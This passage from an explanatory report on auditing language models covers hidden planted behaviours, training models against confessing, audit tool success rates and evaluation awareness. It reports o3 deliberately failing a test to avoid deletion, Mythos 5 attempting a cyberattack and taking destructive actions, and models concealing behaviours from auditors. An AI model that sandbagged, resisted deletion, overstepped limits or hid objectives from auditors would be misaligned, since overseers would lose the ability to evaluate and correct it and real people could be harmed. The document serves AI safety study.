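Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each version against confessing with one of two methods, the more effective of which explicitly penalised confessions.

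The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the success rate over all 56 models, with 16 attempts per model.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
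| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of an answer in place, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% for the easiest half of the document-trained models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for models with the stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty did especially badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

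Interpretability tools helped in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of models, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. The auditor did better still with two of the black-box tools, finding it in 15 of 16 attempts with each.

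Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the models' internals helped to find it. Most of them read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably never triggered the behaviour. When the models with the weaker training against confessing wrote the user's messages themselves, they often wrote as users from Anthropic, because they had learned to imitate their training data. This revealed the condition, and the auditor then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

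The results don't include a false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a real assessor can't act on ten suspicions about every model.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves well only when it identifies its situation as a test would pass most of these checks. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test.

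Developers now report how often their models seem to suspect a test, but they measure it in different ways.

| Model | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | internal signs of awareness that affected a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% of cases |

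The first figure comes from Anthropic, as reported by the Institute for Security and Technology in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The suspicion was most common in tests of resistance to shutdown and of highly autonomous work, where assessors most need natural behaviour. The last figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

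The 43% figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 and is based on internal evidence. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a second AI scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

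This objection matters because the effect can go in either direction. Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a UK AISI test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend that assessors treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

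Good behaviour is less informative if the model suspected it was being tested. A thousand tests without a failure would normally support the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if only the runs without suspicion resemble real use, and the model was suspicious in 43% of runs, the remaining 570 support a limit of about 0.5%. If it was suspicious in 96%, only 40 runs remain, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even these limits could be too low, since the runs without suspicion may also be the ones with the least at stake.

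Assessors can't rely on models to mention that they suspect a test, either. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized". The card also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. From the transcripts alone, the actions might have looked like honest mistakes. But here the analyses detected something that was present, in actions Anthropic had already noticed, so it knew where to look. Finding no sign of deception would be harder to interpret, because the tools may not detect the relevant signal, and sparse features can change when someone merely rewords a prompt.

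### Is partial evidence enough for a decision?

Developers who waited for proof that a model was safe would never release one, so they combine methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and abilities that a deceptive model would need, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing its thoughts down. Each method is incomplete, but a dangerous model would have to get past all of them.

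Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because models' awareness of being tested increasingly distorts evaluations based on behaviour alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats interpretability as one method among several, and warns that partial understanding can create false confidence.

Sceptics reply that the evidence is weakest in the cases that matter most, because a deceptive model would differ from a safe one mainly in situations that tests don't reproduce, and a backdoored model only when its trigger appears. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the hardness results for verification and the ways agents can evade monitoring, and concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended use. He accepts that narrow, well-specified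 problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

The two sides disagree partly because they expect different things from an assessment. Großmann's argument rules out a general guarantee, but a developer who combines methods claims only that the remaining risk is acceptable. The harder dispute is whether the methods miss the same models. If each of three methods misses 40% of dangerous models, 6.4% get past all three when the misses are independent, but 40% do when all three miss the same models.

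The experiments suggest that the tools' failures overlap considerably. The hardest AuditBench models to audit were those trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22%. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chatting alone, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points. Training that helps a model conceal one behaviour can therefore weaken many tools at once. The auditor had only one extra tool at a time, though, and might have done better with several.

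Taylor's blue team combined several methods, but the evidence conflicted, and the team relied too heavily on the transcripts, which were misleading. Combining methods helps only if the assessor knows how often each one is wrong.

Passing an audit can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and safe models always pass. If the audit catches 22% of the bad models, a pass lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 8%. If it catches 87%, as the best tool did with document-trained models that had weaker training against confessing, a pass lowers the probability to about 1.5%. An assessor who doesn't know which detection rate applies can't tell which probability to use.

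These planted behaviours may be a poor guide to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves traces that can make a model easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed gradually. On the other hand, the red team in the sandbagging game trained its models specifically to defeat auditors, which ordinary training doesn't do. A malicious developer could even plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

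The case for partial evidence is stronger when a decision doesn't depend on detecting a hidden property. A developer worried about sandbagging can train every model on a few correct answers before measuring its abilities, without first finding out which models sandbag. A developer worried about leaks can filter the outputs. The Institute for Security and Technology would give less weight to tests before release and more to gradual deployment with close monitoring. This limits the harm from a missed problem, but the monitoring has to work, and UK AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

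On current evidence, these methods can support decisions about abilities that assessors can test directly and about behaviour that is common in ordinary use, but not a confident claim that a capable model has no hidden objective. Adding more methods won't change that until someone has measured the methods' errors on models that are hard to audit.

### Safety questions and the queries that replace them

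In each row below, the second column gives a query that assessors can answer with current methods, at least for some models.

| Safety question | Restricted query | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model lack a dangerous ability? | Does it fail these tasks even after training on a few correct answers? | Abilities that better prompts, tools or training would bring out |
| How often will it misbehave in use? | How often does a monitor flag misbehaviour in these tests? | Cases the monitor misses, uses unlike the tests, and natural behaviour if the model suspects a test |
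| Can any prompt extract this secret? | Does any prompt on this list reveal it in a form the judge recognises? | Other prompts, disguised leaks and other ways of running the model |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Can an auditor with these tools identify one in the time available? | Well-concealed objectives, and any firm conclusion from a clean result |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | Does any trigger of this shape usually work? | Triggers of other shapes, and those that work too rarely to count |
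| Does it behave the same when nobody is testing it? | Do internal signs connect suspicion of a test to its choices? | Suspicion the tools miss, and the direction and size of the effect |
| Which components cause a dangerous behaviour? | Which circuit reproduces it on these inputs and has one part that it needs? | Backup mechanisms, and causes that act only on other inputs |
| Will an agent ever cause harm? | Does it cause harm within a fixed number of simulated steps? | Later harm, rare failures and situations the simulation leaves out |
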